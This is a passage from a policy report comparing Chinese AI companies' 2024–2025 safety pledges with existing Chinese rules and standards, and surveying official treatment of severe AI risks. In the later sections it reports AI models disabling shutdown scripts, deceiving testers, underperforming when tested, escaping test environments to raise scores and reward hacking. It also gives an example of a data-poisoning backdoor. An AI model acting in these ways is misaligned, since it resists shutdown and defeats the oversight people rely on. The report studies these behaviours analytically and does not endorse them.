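The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies' safety practices twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies in six areas and draws on an outside panel of experts. Three of the nine, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, belong to groups that signed the 2024 Commitments.

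DeepSeek received a failing grade, as did xAI in the United States and Mistral in Europe. The Future of Life Institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the best grade was only a C+, for Anthropic, and that Meta came fourth and xAI seventh. Since only three companies failed, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai must have taken fifth and sixth place. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), all three Chinese companies were well behind the top three, though the institute saw promising steps by some companies in their tier.

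These grades are only indirect evidence about the Chinese pledges, because the panel judges safety practices in general and doesn't check the 2024 Commitments one by one. A company that reports its test results to Chinese regulators but not to the public probably gets less credit than one that publishes them. Still, the signatories did promise to publish safety information.

Signing a pledge does not ensure compliance in other countries either. The Carnegie Endowment lists xAI among the companies that signed the Seoul Commitments. AI Frontiers calls compliance with those commitments patchy worldwide, and found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

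### Developments in 2026

There is no sign of a new or revised Chinese pledge in 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, which follows the subject closely, reported none in its headlines from May to October, including those on that year's World AI Conference. The newsletter would probably have put a revision with new signatories in a headline.

American companies revised their promises in 2026, mostly by weakening them. Axios reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 Chinese text contains a promise to pause. Zhipu, however, made one by signing the Seoul Commitments, under which companies agree not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below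 set limits.

Some Chinese developers have taken new safety measures. In September and October, headlines in *AI Safety in China* mentioned a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and efforts to curb cyberattacks with Kimi. The first two fit what Z.ai and ByteDance promised in 2024. But Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, had not signed the pledge as of the start of the year, so companies evidently take such steps for other reasons too.

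## Which pledges repeat existing duties

In the 2024 Commitments, companies promised to put someone in charge of AI safety, test their models, protect data and explain their models' limitations. Chinese rules already required much of this from companies that offer AI services to the public. How much the pledges repeat those rules depends on how closely a pledge must match a rule to count as repetition.

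### Three tests for a restatement

A pledge repeats an existing duty if it commits the company to the same act, with the same object, in the same circumstances. The act is what the company has to do, such as testing or encrypting. The object is what the company protects or looks for, such as user data or political content. The circumstances are which models are covered and when the duty applies, for example before a release.

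Other pledges extend a duty, add something new or dilute a duty by leaving out its exact terms.

| Category | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | The same act, object and circumstances | The law requires an emergency plan for network incidents, and companies promise to have one |
| Extension | The same act, but for more models, more often or for more risks | The rules require tests of public chatbots, and companies promise to test products sold abroad as well |
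| Addition | A new act, or a familiar act with a different object | The rules require a search for prohibited content, and companies promise to search for poisoned data |
| Dilution | The same act, object and circumstances, without the exact terms | The rules set pass marks, and companies promise to set "realistic" baselines |

These categories compare what the texts require. A pledge that adds to existing duties can still be worth very little if the new promise is vague or easy to keep.

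This section compares the 2024 Commitments only with duties in force in December 2024. Many of those duties come from the Interim Measures and TC260-003. TC260-003 isn't binding by itself, but companies had to assess themselves against it when they filed, so its requirements count here as duties for services that need filing. A stricter reader could exclude it, and some restatements would then count as extensions because the Interim Measures are much less detailed.

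Other duties come from older, more general rules. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) is a translation of the rules on recommendation algorithms (the algorithm rules), which took effect in March 2022. These rules also cover "generative or synthetic–type" algorithms, so they apply to chatbots as well as news feeds. Unlike the Interim Measures, they set their own fines, of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, for serious breaches or for refusing to correct a breach.

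The Cybersecurity Law applies to anyone who runs a network in mainland China, whether or not they use AI. The article numbers below follow DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), the version in force when the companies signed, rather than the amended text in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law* (2025). The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) covers data in general, and its *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) covers personal information.

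### The pledges clause by clause

A single commitment often contains several promises, so the table separates them. The third column shows whether each promise repeats an existing duty for a public service that needs filing. The fourth shows the same for models outside the AI rules, such as those a company offers only abroad or only as downloadable weights. Only the general laws on networks and data apply to the company's mainland work on those models. The table leaves out Commitment VI, on frontier research, which raises separate questions about severe risks.

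| Promise | Nearest duty | Public services | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I.** Put someone in charge of AI safety | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 21; TC260-003, section 9.1 | Restatement | Extension |
| Set up a team to assess risks | Algorithm rules, Art. 7 | Restatement | Extension |
| Set "realistic" risk baselines | TC260-003, sections 5 and 9 | Dilution | Extension |
| Take safety measures when releasing models openly | None | Addition | Addition |
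| Manage risks throughout development and use | Algorithm rules, Arts. 7 and 8; Interim Measures, Arts. 4, 7 and 14 | Dilution | Extension |
| **II.** Test models before release | Interim Measures, Art. 17; TC260-003, section 9 | Restatement | Extension |
| Test models before updates | TC260-003, section 7(h) | Extension | Extension |
| Use red-teaming | None | Addition | Addition |
| Give priority to reasoning and to fields such as healthcare and law | TC260-003, section 7(a) and Appendix A.5 | Extension | Extension |
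| **III.** Have data security policies and technical measures | Data Security Law, Art. 27 | Restatement | Restatement |
| Detect and deal with data poisoning | TC260-003, section 5 (different object) | Addition | Addition |
| Keep training data accurate and reliable | Interim Measures, Art. 7 | Restatement | Extension |
| Encrypt operational data and restrict access | Cybersecurity Law, Arts. 21 and 42; Personal Information Protection Law, Art. 51 | Restatement | Restatement |
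| Stop models from revealing data without authorisation | Cybersecurity Law, Arts. 40 and 42; Interim Measures, Art. 11 | Restatement | Restatement |
| **IV.** Monitor and protect software and hardware | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 21 | Restatement | Restatement |
| Carry out regular penetration tests | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 38 (critical infrastructure only) | Addition | Addition |
| Find and report weaknesses | Cybersecurity Law, Arts. 22 and 25 | Dilution | Dilution |
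| Have a procedure for incidents | Cybersecurity Law, Art. 25; algorithm rules, Art. 7 | Restatement | Restatement |
| **V.** Publish safety governance practices | Algorithm rules, Art. 7 (service rules only) | Addition | Addition |
| Explain what a model does, where it fits and its limits | Interim Measures, Art. 10; TC260-003, section 7(b) | Restatement | Extension |
| Inform the public about risks | TC260-003, section 5.2(b) (copyright and similar risks only) | Extension | Extension |
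| **VII (2025).** Join international discussions and share experience | Interim Measures, Art. 6 (encouragement only) | Addition | Addition |
| Educate the public and help narrow the gap in access to AI | Interim Measures, Art. 10 (users only) | Extension | Extension |

For a public service, 13 of the 21 promises in Commitments I to V only restate or dilute existing duties. For other models, 6 do. The two columns differ because China's AI rules cover services for the mainland public, while most of the pledges apply to a company's AI models in general. The exact numbers depend on how one divides the text, and some promises matter much more than others.

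Standards that took effect on 1 November 2025 impose duties closer to some of the pledges, but those duties don't change the verdicts for 2024.

| Promise | Later duty | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with data poisoning | GB/T 45654, section 5.1 | Companies must check models for backdoors, which poisoned data can create. The companion standard on training data makes the search for poisoned data optional |
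| Protect systems against attack | GB/T 45654, section 5.3 | Monitoring of what users type must also cover data theft and adversarial attacks |
| Have a procedure for incidents | GB/T 45654, section 5.3 | Companies need emergency measures for the model itself, whereas the pledge covers only infrastructure |

### Security and data protection

The pledges repeat the law most closely on cybersecurity and customer data. Article 21 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to name the people responsible for security, protect their systems against attack, monitor them, use measures such as encryption, and keep network logs for at least six months. Article 25 also requires emergency plans. Commitment IV covers the same duties in more general language, but it includes a promise to make improvements after an incident, whereas Article 25 mentions only "remedial measures".

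Customer data has similar protection. Article 40 of the Cybersecurity Law already requires operators to keep user information confidential. A model that repeats one customer's document to another customer discloses it, just as an employee would by forwarding it. Article 51 of the Personal Information Protection Law also requires security measures for personal information, such as encryption and limits on what staff may do with the data.

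These promises repeat existing duties even for models that the AI rules don't cover, because the underlying laws apply whether or not a company offers AI to the public.

The pledge to report weaknesses requires less than the existing duty. Under Article 22, a provider that finds a security flaw in its product must fix it immediately, inform users and report it to the authorities. The signatories promise only to "identify and report" weaknesses in their infrastructure, without specifying to whom, so an internal memo could be enough.

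Penetration tests are harder to classify. TC260-003 required regular audits of code and development frameworks, but reading code for weaknesses is different from trying to break into a running system. Under Article 38 of the Cybersecurity Law, operators of critical infrastructure must inspect their networks and assess the risks at least once a year. Public communications count as critical infrastructure where a failure could seriously endanger national security or people's livelihoods. For China Mobile, penetration tests may therefore be one way to carry out an inspection the law already requires, while for a developer such as DeepSeek they are more likely to go beyond existing duties. This conclusion is less certain than most because the Cybersecurity Law also refers to a multi-level protection system, whose detailed standards may require more testing of important networks.

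### Testing before release

A public service can't file without a security assessment, so the promise to test it before release repeats an existing duty. This report doesn't also count the promise as a dilution, even though the companies replace TC260-003's sample sizes and pass marks with the word "rigorously". The table already counts the missing pass marks under risk baselines, and counting them again would exaggerate how much the pledge leaves out.

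The promise extends the duty to models released in other ways, for example only abroad. But it applies only before "release or update". If a company uses a model only in-house and never releases it, neither the rules nor this promise clearly requires a test. Commitment I covers such a model in a general way, through risk management during development and use.

The signatories' promise to test before any update goes further than TC260-003, which requires companies to have a procedure for new assessments after "important" updates. Suppose a company updates its chatbot 26 times a year and considers two of those updates important. It would need two new assessments under TC260-003 and 26 rounds of testing under the pledge. Article 8 of the algorithm rules also requires regular checks of models, but it doesn't set an interval or link the checks to updates.

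Some of the fields the pledge prioritizes already had special rules. TC260-003 required protective measures suited to the risk in medical and financial information services, among others, and two of the 31 risks it lists concern bad answers in sensitive services such as medicine. This promise therefore adds little for a medical chatbot. Education, law and general reasoning are newly named priorities.

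The promise to red-team adds to existing duties because TC260-003 required only tests with stored questions, and working through a fixed list isn't red-teaming. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) instead treats the required bank of 2,000 questions as the red-teaming mentioned in the pledge, which would make the promise a restatement.

### Data poisoning and corpus screening

The promise to detect data poisoning resembles corpus screening, but it has a different object: planted material instead of prohibited content.

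An attacker could publish thousands of programming examples in which a rare comment always comes before code with a security flaw. A model trained on them may learn to write flawed code whenever a user includes that comment. None of the examples contains political or discriminatory content, so a keyword filter would let them through. The filter would block an essay criticising the Communist Party, even though nobody planted it to corrupt a model.

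The promise partly repeats existing duties and is new mainly for poisoned data that comes from outside the company. Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires effective measures to improve the accuracy of training data, and poisoned data is often inaccurate. But a company could follow Article 7 by removing ordinary errors without ever looking for an attack. Article 21 of the Cybersecurity Law requires protection against the falsification of network data, which covers an attacker who breaks into a company's servers and alters a dataset. It doesn't seem to cover false material that the company collects from a public website.

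The neighbouring promise to keep training data accurate restates Article 7, although it sounds stronger in English because the companies promise to "ensure" accuracy, while Article 7 only requires them to improve it. The Chinese text of the 2025 version, which CnAISDA published beside the English, uses the verb 把控 (*bakong*), which is closer to "keep under control".

### Disclosing limits and disclosing governance

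The promise to explain a model's limits nearly repeats an existing duty. TC260-003 required services to disclose their limitations, suitable users and suitable uses, along with a summary of the models and algorithms behind them. Unlike the pledge, it also specified where this information should appear, such as the homepage, the service agreement or the API documentation.

The pledge also mentions the model's "capabilities", but the Chinese word in the 2025 version, 功能 (*gongneng*), normally means "functions". A company could keep this promise by stating that its model writes text and answers questions, without reporting whether it can, for example, find software flaws. For models released only as weights, even this would go beyond the existing duty, because TC260-003 applied to services. The company would have to describe the model's limits in the documents that accompany the download.

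The pledge to publish safety governance practices seems to be new. Articles 7 and 16 of the algorithm rules require companies to publish the rules of their service and the basic principles, purposes and main workings of their algorithms. A user might learn why an app recommends a certain video, but not who can stop an unsafe release or how the company investigates an incident. Companies give regulators much more detail in their assessment reports, which they don't have to publish. The pledge could therefore give the public information that previously went only to officials.

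### Open releases and risk baselines

The promise to take safety measures when releasing models openly has no clear counterpart in the existing rules, since the Interim Measures don't seem to cover publishing weights alone. TC260-003 mentions open source several times, but only for data, code and frameworks that a company takes from others. Singer also singles out this promise and notes that Chinese developers are especially competitive in open models.

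The promise is new but weak because it commits the companies only to "appropriate" measures. A developer could keep it by testing the model without its external filters, delaying the release of a risky version or simply adding a warning to the licence. In July 2025, CAICT launched a separate Open-Source Safety Initiative with partners including Ant Group and the British Standards Institution. According to City News Service's *Open-Source Safety Initiatives Unveiled as AI Agents Enter Everyday Business* (2025), the initiative calls for safety standards, secure infrastructure, responsible use and international cooperation. It is another appeal to the industry, so it doesn't turn the promise into a duty.

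The pledge to set risk baselines may also be partly new. Services offered to the public already have to meet exact pass marks for political content and the other listed risks, so a promise to set "realistic" baselines for these is weaker than the existing duty. But CAICT's January 2026 report advises companies to decide how much frontier AI risk they will accept, and the rules set no limit for that. The pledge allows companies to go beyond the rules, for example by setting a maximum success rate for automated cyberattacks, but does not require it.

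### The commitment added in 2025

Commitment VII dates from July 2025, when the most closely related legal provisions were the same as in December 2024. Article 6 of the Interim Measures encourages international exchange and participation in writing international rules, and Article 7 of the Cybersecurity Law makes international cooperation the state's task. Neither requires companies to take part, so the pledge goes beyond their existing duties. AI Frontiers describes the 2025 version as only a slight expansion of the original pledges.

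The pledge on public education is closer to an existing duty. Article 10 of the Interim Measures requires providers to guide their users towards a scientific understanding and lawful use of generative AI. The 2025 text extends this to the general public and adds skills training. A company that already publishes a beginner's guide for its users could partly fulfil the pledge by making it available to everyone.

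### What the pledges leave out

Most of what the companies promised for public services was already in the rules, but the pledges leave out much of what the rules contain. The core of the filing tests is political content and numerical limits. Neither version of the pledges mentions socialist core values, incitement against the state, separatism or any other category of prohibited political content, and neither sets pass marks, sample sizes or minimum numbers of questions.

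Commitments I to V touch on at most 5 of TC260-003's 31 risks: trade secrets, privacy, personal information, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services. The 2024 version of Commitment VI also mentions discrimination. None of the eight political and related risks appears.

The pledges also leave out the duties to label generated images and videos, handle complaints, protect minors from addiction, respect copyright, report illegal content, and have a legal ground for training on personal information.

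The silence on political content has at least three possible explanations. The drafters may have wanted a document that foreign readers would accept. They may also have seen no need to promise what the CAC already enforces, especially since the alliance works under a different ministry. Or they may have considered political content part of *anquan* and therefore covered by every promise about "safety and security".

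China Media Project supports the third explanation. It argues that foreign readers should interpret the pledge through the content standards, and notes that 10 of the 17 original signatories contributed to GB/T 45654. Many signatories already knew the subject when they signed, since nine of them or their affiliates were among the drafting organisations of TC260-003, published ten months before the pledge.

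China Media Project also describes sample questions that an important participant in the drafting helped write. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible national security risk. This shows how broadly a company may have to interpret "safety" when it files a service.

China Media Project then asked models from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models described the government's support for ethnic cultures without recommending any programme. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but also promoted the government's work. These answers are good evidence that political rules shape the models, but weaker evidence about the pledge's effect, because the companies have to follow the content rules whether or not they sign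 it.

CAICT drafted the pledge, and its own publications offer better support because they show how it uses the relevant terms. Its January 2026 report says that red-teamers should try to make a model leak information, evade ethical norms and cross "red lines". It also says that the alliance's safety benchmark covers content security, data security and ethics, and helps companies stay within compliance limits.

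Even so, the testing commitment prioritizes reasoning and professional fields and doesn't require any political test. Most plausibly, a signatory may count its political tests towards the commitment but doesn't have to run them. This makes the commitment easier to meet, since a company could reuse its filing tests and add only a modest amount of red-teaming.

### Can a repeated duty still add something?

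A promise to do what the law already requires can still matter to other people, even if the company may gain little from it. The clearest benefit is wider scope, since seven of the 13 promises that add no new duties for a public chatbot extend existing duties to other models. For example, the Interim Measures don't protect someone in Brazil who uses a Chinese model with no mainland version, but the developer has still promised to test the model and explain its limits.

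Disclosure is another possible benefit. Customers and researchers could compare a company's practices with those of its competitors if it published what it now tells only regulators. They could also notice if the company later lowered its standards.

The pledge also has an audience abroad. In the preamble to the English version, the China AI Industry Alliance describes such commitments as "key to earning the trust of the global community". In the 2025 text, the English preamble refers to the trust of the "international community", whereas the Chinese uses 社会信任 (*shehui xinren*), the trust of society. A foreign buyer who can't read Chinese filing rules may find a one-page pledge in English more useful, even if little in it is new in China.

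A pledge can also become a basis for regulation. Singer writes that recommendations and an industry pledge produced by working groups in the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Current promises on red-teaming or open releases might likewise become duties later. This benefit comes mainly from new promises, though, because restated duties are already in the rules.

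The main objection is that a vague promise adds nothing to an exact rule. If two companies run similar public chatbots and only one has signed the pledge, both still have to reach a 90% pass rate on content, protect user data and report security flaws. Regulators can order corrections or suspend the service if either company fails. The signatory has also promised "realistic" baselines, but nobody can use that promise to demand a pass rate of 91%. The Standardization Law makes companies liable when they fall short of standards they have announced, but the pledge isn't a standard.

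Pledges that repeat existing duties can also make a company look more generous than it is. CAICT's examples of good practice include Alibaba's requirements on content and personal information, which CAICT itself describes in terms of compliance. A foreign reader may take this for voluntary safety work, but any company must do much of it to file a chatbot with regulators.

Chinese law expects industry bodies to write pledges. Article 11 of the Cybersecurity Law tells internet industry organisations to strengthen self-discipline and write codes of behaviour for their members. The algorithm rules encourage similar efforts. The existence of a pledge is therefore weak evidence that companies wanted to do more than the law requires.

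The objection that the pledges repeat existing duties is convincing for a chatbot filed with regulators in mainland China, because regulators can enforce more precise versions of most of the promises. It is weaker for models that the AI rules don't cover and for pledges to disclose information that only regulators would otherwise see. The value of the pledges in those cases depends on whether companies keep them, and the companies' disclosures so far are too generic for a customer abroad to tell whether they do.

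## Severe risks in the rules and in the pledges

Of the pledges, Commitment VI comes closest to addressing severe risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological or chemical weapons, major cyberattacks, or loss of human control over AI. The 2024 version mentions the "uncontrollable elements" of agents and robots, and the 2025 version mentions the abuse of advanced AI. The clearest precedent for either version in the filing documents is a single sentence in TC260-003.

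### The sentence in TC260-003

In its general provisions, TC260 tells providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and to be cautious about AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify". They must also focus on the danger that people could use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

The sentence on long-term risks is formally mandatory, because it uses "shall", while TC260-003 uses "should" for recommendations. But a company doesn't have to do anything in particular to comply with it. The security assessment covers only Chapters 5 to 8, and for each provision in them the company records whether it conforms and attaches evidence. The sentence on long-term risks is in Chapter 4, so a company can leave biological weapons out of its report and still conclude that it fully meets the requirements.

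The tests don't fill this gap, because the list of 31 risks doesn't mention weapons, malware, deception or self-replication. Even if a company added weapons questions, they would hardly affect the result. If 40 of the 2,000 questions in the content bank were about weapons, a sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them. A model that gave dangerous answers to all 20 and acceptable answers to everything else would score 98%, far above the 90% pass mark.

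The sentence also applies only to companies that provide a service, so it doesn't cover a model that is still in the laboratory, even if the model can copy itself or deceive its testers.

### What GB/T 45654 leaves out

GB/T 45654 does not include the sentence. The standard has no chapter of general provisions, and neither its main text nor its two appendices mention weapons, malware, self-replication or AI that deceives people. Its introduction refers only to "new cybersecurity risks and challenges".

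The provisions that come closest to addressing severe risks mostly protect the model from other people. Companies must check the model for backdoors, monitor user input for attacks, and have emergency measures for the model. They also need extra protection when a service is used in critical infrastructure, automatic control or public security (a new addition). A backdoor check might catch one form of deception, in which a model behaves well until a planted phrase triggers different behavior. It wouldn't necessarily catch a model that had learned by itself to behave better during tests.

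The drafters haven't explained the omission. One likely reason is that the new standard's second appendix gives an evaluation method, an expected result and a rule for judging compliance for each group of requirements, and these would be hard to write for an instruction to "pay close attention". It is less likely that the committee had stopped worrying about severe risks, because it published a much fuller account of them in September 2024, while the standard was still a draft. A company that prepares its filing from GB/T 45654 will find less about severe risks than in TC260-003.

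### Commitment VI compared with existing duties

The table applies the same comparison to Commitment VI as to the other pledges. It covers the promises about safety.

| Promise | Nearest Chinese rule or requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assess agents and embodied AI for "uncontrollable elements" (2024) | TC260-003, Chapter 4: be cautious about AI that may deceive, copy or modify itself | Addition, because the companies promise an assessment |
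| Assess them for bias and discrimination (2024) | Interim Measures, Art. 4; nine of the risks in TC260-003 | Extension to products outside the rules on public services |
| Share research findings with the public (2024) | None | Addition |
| Strengthen the assessment of abuse in frontier fields (2025) | TC260-003, Chapter 4: focus on malware and on biological and chemical weapons | Addition, but with vaguer dangers |
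| Prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios (2025) | Interim Measures, Art. 14: warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law with the service | Extension, from responding to abuse to preventing it |

Commitment VI therefore had domestic precedents, but they were weak or covered only part of the subject. Article 14 is the only binding duty in the table that deals with misuse in general. It requires a provider to act if it discovers that a customer is using its chatbot to plan a cyberattack, but not to check before launch whether the chatbot would help with one.

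The companies promise to assess dangers, while TC260-003 only requires paying attention to them. But TC260-003 is more specific about the dangers, since it names biological and chemical weapons and the 2025 pledge doesn't.

### The Governance Framework from 2024 to 2026

The Governance Framework, the non-binding document that TC260 has revised every September since 2024, contains the fuller account of severe risks. Its first version came out three months before the 2024 Commitments, so their drafters could have used it.

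TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) explains how AI could make it much easier for people without expertise to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also covers automated cyberattacks and cyber weapons that find and exploit software flaws. It describes loss of control as a future risk, in which AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans.

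The proposed countermeasures are uneven. Under the proposals, developers would keep sensitive data about weapons out of training and improve their ability to trace what customers use an AI system for. Loss of control is listed among the ethical risks, for which the countermeasures are filters against discrimination and emergency controls for AI in important sectors. Neither would do much to determine whether a model was likely to escape control.

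Version 1.0 also proposes registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold, but it doesn't specify the threshold. A powerful model used only internally by its developer might then have to be registered, although it doesn't require filing today.

Version 1.0's governance measures include a call for industry associations to write self-regulation conventions that "exceed regulatory requirements". An official technical committee therefore wanted voluntary pledges to go further than the law, and severe risks were an obvious subject for such pledges.

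The second version, in September 2025, gave loss of control more prominence. According to China Daily, it added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, called this a "major leap", saying the main aim had shifted from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The name Wang Yingchun also appears among the main drafters of GB/T 45654, which contains nothing comparable.

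Version 2.0 was also more specific about misuse. In it, TC260 warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it only called for better assessment of how security flaws spread between models. But Carnegie considered the acknowledgement significant because Chinese developers rely heavily on open releases.

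The third version, released on 14 September 2026, describes loss of control as something that has begun to happen. TC260 lists models that obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive their testers, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and of models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested. Other models broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

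Version 3.0 also has a new section on cybersecurity. One of the three risks it lists is that an agent with a legitimate task could decide by itself to attack a computer system to finish the job. The preface adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself in repeated steps, and the possibility that the speed and direction of progress could exceed humans' ability to foresee and control them. An appendix sets out a risk management framework for agents.

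TC260 also says in this version that users can remove or weaken open models' safeguards, and that the developer can't repair every copy after release. It criticises closed models too, because outsiders have trouble checking how their safeguards work.

### Has any of this entered the filing system?

The published filing requirements include no test for weapons knowledge, autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control. The clearest example is GB/T 45654, which TC260 prepared. It came out seven months after the first Governance Framework called for keeping weapons data out of training, but it does not include that requirement.

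Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported in early 2025 that plans for other technical standards included frontier risks. A later standard on responding to AI emergencies mentions these risks only briefly, according to *AI Safety in China*.

Chinese officials say that testing is incomplete. In CCTV's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, which helped to draft version 3.0, said there was an urgent need to establish regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Guardrails stop a model from helping with a weapon or a cyberattack, so the regulator is admitting a considerable gap three years after filing began.

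In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another drafting body, described an evaluation system that combines self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators. Filing already includes self-assessment and official tests, but applying such a system to severe risks would go well beyond current practice.

The framework may still affect companies before it becomes a rule. In an interview published in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Wen agreed that it isn't mandatory, but thought following it would also earn companies their users' trust. Officials could also ask about weapons or cyberattacks during a filing test. But companies can't prepare for an unwritten standard, and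 outsiders can't tell whether officials ask about these risks, because the CAC doesn't publish its questions.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about version 2.0, interprets the yearly revisions as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing into new binding law. The CAC has since shown that it is willing to make new rules by issuing binding measures on humanlike AI, but it has started with chatbot companions rather than weapons or loss of control.

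### Official statements and draft laws in 2026

Chinese leaders spoke more openly about the risk of losing control of AI in 2026 than before. Premier Li Qiang said at the World AI Conference in July 2025 that humanity should always control AI, Concordia AI reported. At the same conference a year later, Xi Jinping made his first known reference to loss-of-control risks specific to AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*.

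DigiChina doubts that this shows concern about alignment in the usual sense, meaning the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Chinese officials could also use "control" to mean the state's control over companies and users. But Xi distinguished between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, which DigiChina considers a possible sign of worry about flaws in the models themselves. Version 3.0 of the Governance Framework, published two months later, supports that interpretation, because it uses the same two terms and its inherent risks include models that deceive testers and refuse instructions. Whatever Xi meant, the committee that writes the CAC's technical standards clearly has alignment failures in mind.

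*AI Safety in China* reported on 10 September that the CAC itself had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), published the day version 3.0 came out, says Chinese policymakers had already prepared for some of the risks that researchers at the US developer Anthropic were warning about.

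China has not accepted a slowdown in AI development. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the foreign ministry dismissed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering". Later that month, on a visit to Washington, Xi said that AI must stay under human control and called for joint efforts to prevent its misuse. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. These arrangements between states don't require Chinese developers to test anything.

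Official attention also varies by danger. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, China's arms control white paper mentioned the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, but not AI's role in other weapons of mass destruction or in cyberattacks. The same issue covers a report by a state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. If the think tank was CAICT, as seems probable, that ranking might help explain why the pledge CAICT drafted lost its reference to "uncontrollable elements" in 2025.

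A national AI law could turn some of these concerns into duties. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, China University of Political Science and Law, and Nanjing University have published separate drafts, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The Nanjing draft, released on 9 April 2026, is a short "basic law" of general principles that regulators would build on with more specific rules. Under such a law, companies would still have to wait for a regulation or standard to learn which dangers to test for and what results were acceptable.

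These drafts are recommendations with no official status. The people who wrote them may still have some influence, because China University of Political Science and Law also helped draft TC260-003 and GB/T 45654.

### Testing and precautions without a rule

Chinese researchers have been much more precise about severe risks. In July 2025, the same month as the revised pledge, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which sets two limits for each danger. A model below the "yellow line" is suitable for normal release with continued monitoring. The developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict use if the model crosses that line, and suspend development or release if it crosses the "red line".

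A companion report applied these limits to leading models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none did for cyberattacks or AI research. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers couldn't rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line. The Shanghai laboratory had also helped draft TC260-003, so the people who write China's standards had access to expertise in testing for severe risks.

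More recent results are less reassuring. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform evaluates models independently of their developers. Its risk index combines scores for what a model can do in dangerous fields and how well its safeguards work. Its report on the first quarter of 2026 showed that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to *AI Safety in China*. In August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

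Part of the increase in August may be due to a change in the tests, since Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July. An index can also rise because models become more capable, even if their developers are no more careless. But the first-quarter results match the pledge's shift in 2025 from loss of control to misuse. This is probably a coincidence, since developers have commercial reasons to prevent misuse apart from the pledge.

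The best example of a precaution by a single company is Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The model was nearly as good at hacking as US models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The company presented the model as a benefit to defenders of computer systems, but the ability to find flaws is just as useful to attackers.

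*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai held back the weights because of this risk. A developer can block abusive customers while a model runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Delaying their release gives defenders time to repair flaws first.

No Chinese rule clearly required the delay. The delay is consistent with Z.ai's 2024 promise on open releases, but the company had also signed the Seoul Commitments, which include setting risk thresholds, so it is hard to attribute the delay to the Chinese pledge in particular.

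Other companies have taken steps that are harder to assess. ByteDance set up a new safety department, and DeepSeek worked on preventing reward hacking by agents, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. Both were in the news in October 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*. Reward hacking is relevant to loss of control because some of the test-environment escapes described in version 3.0 happened when models were trying to improve their scores.

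### Did the pledges go beyond the rules on severe risks?

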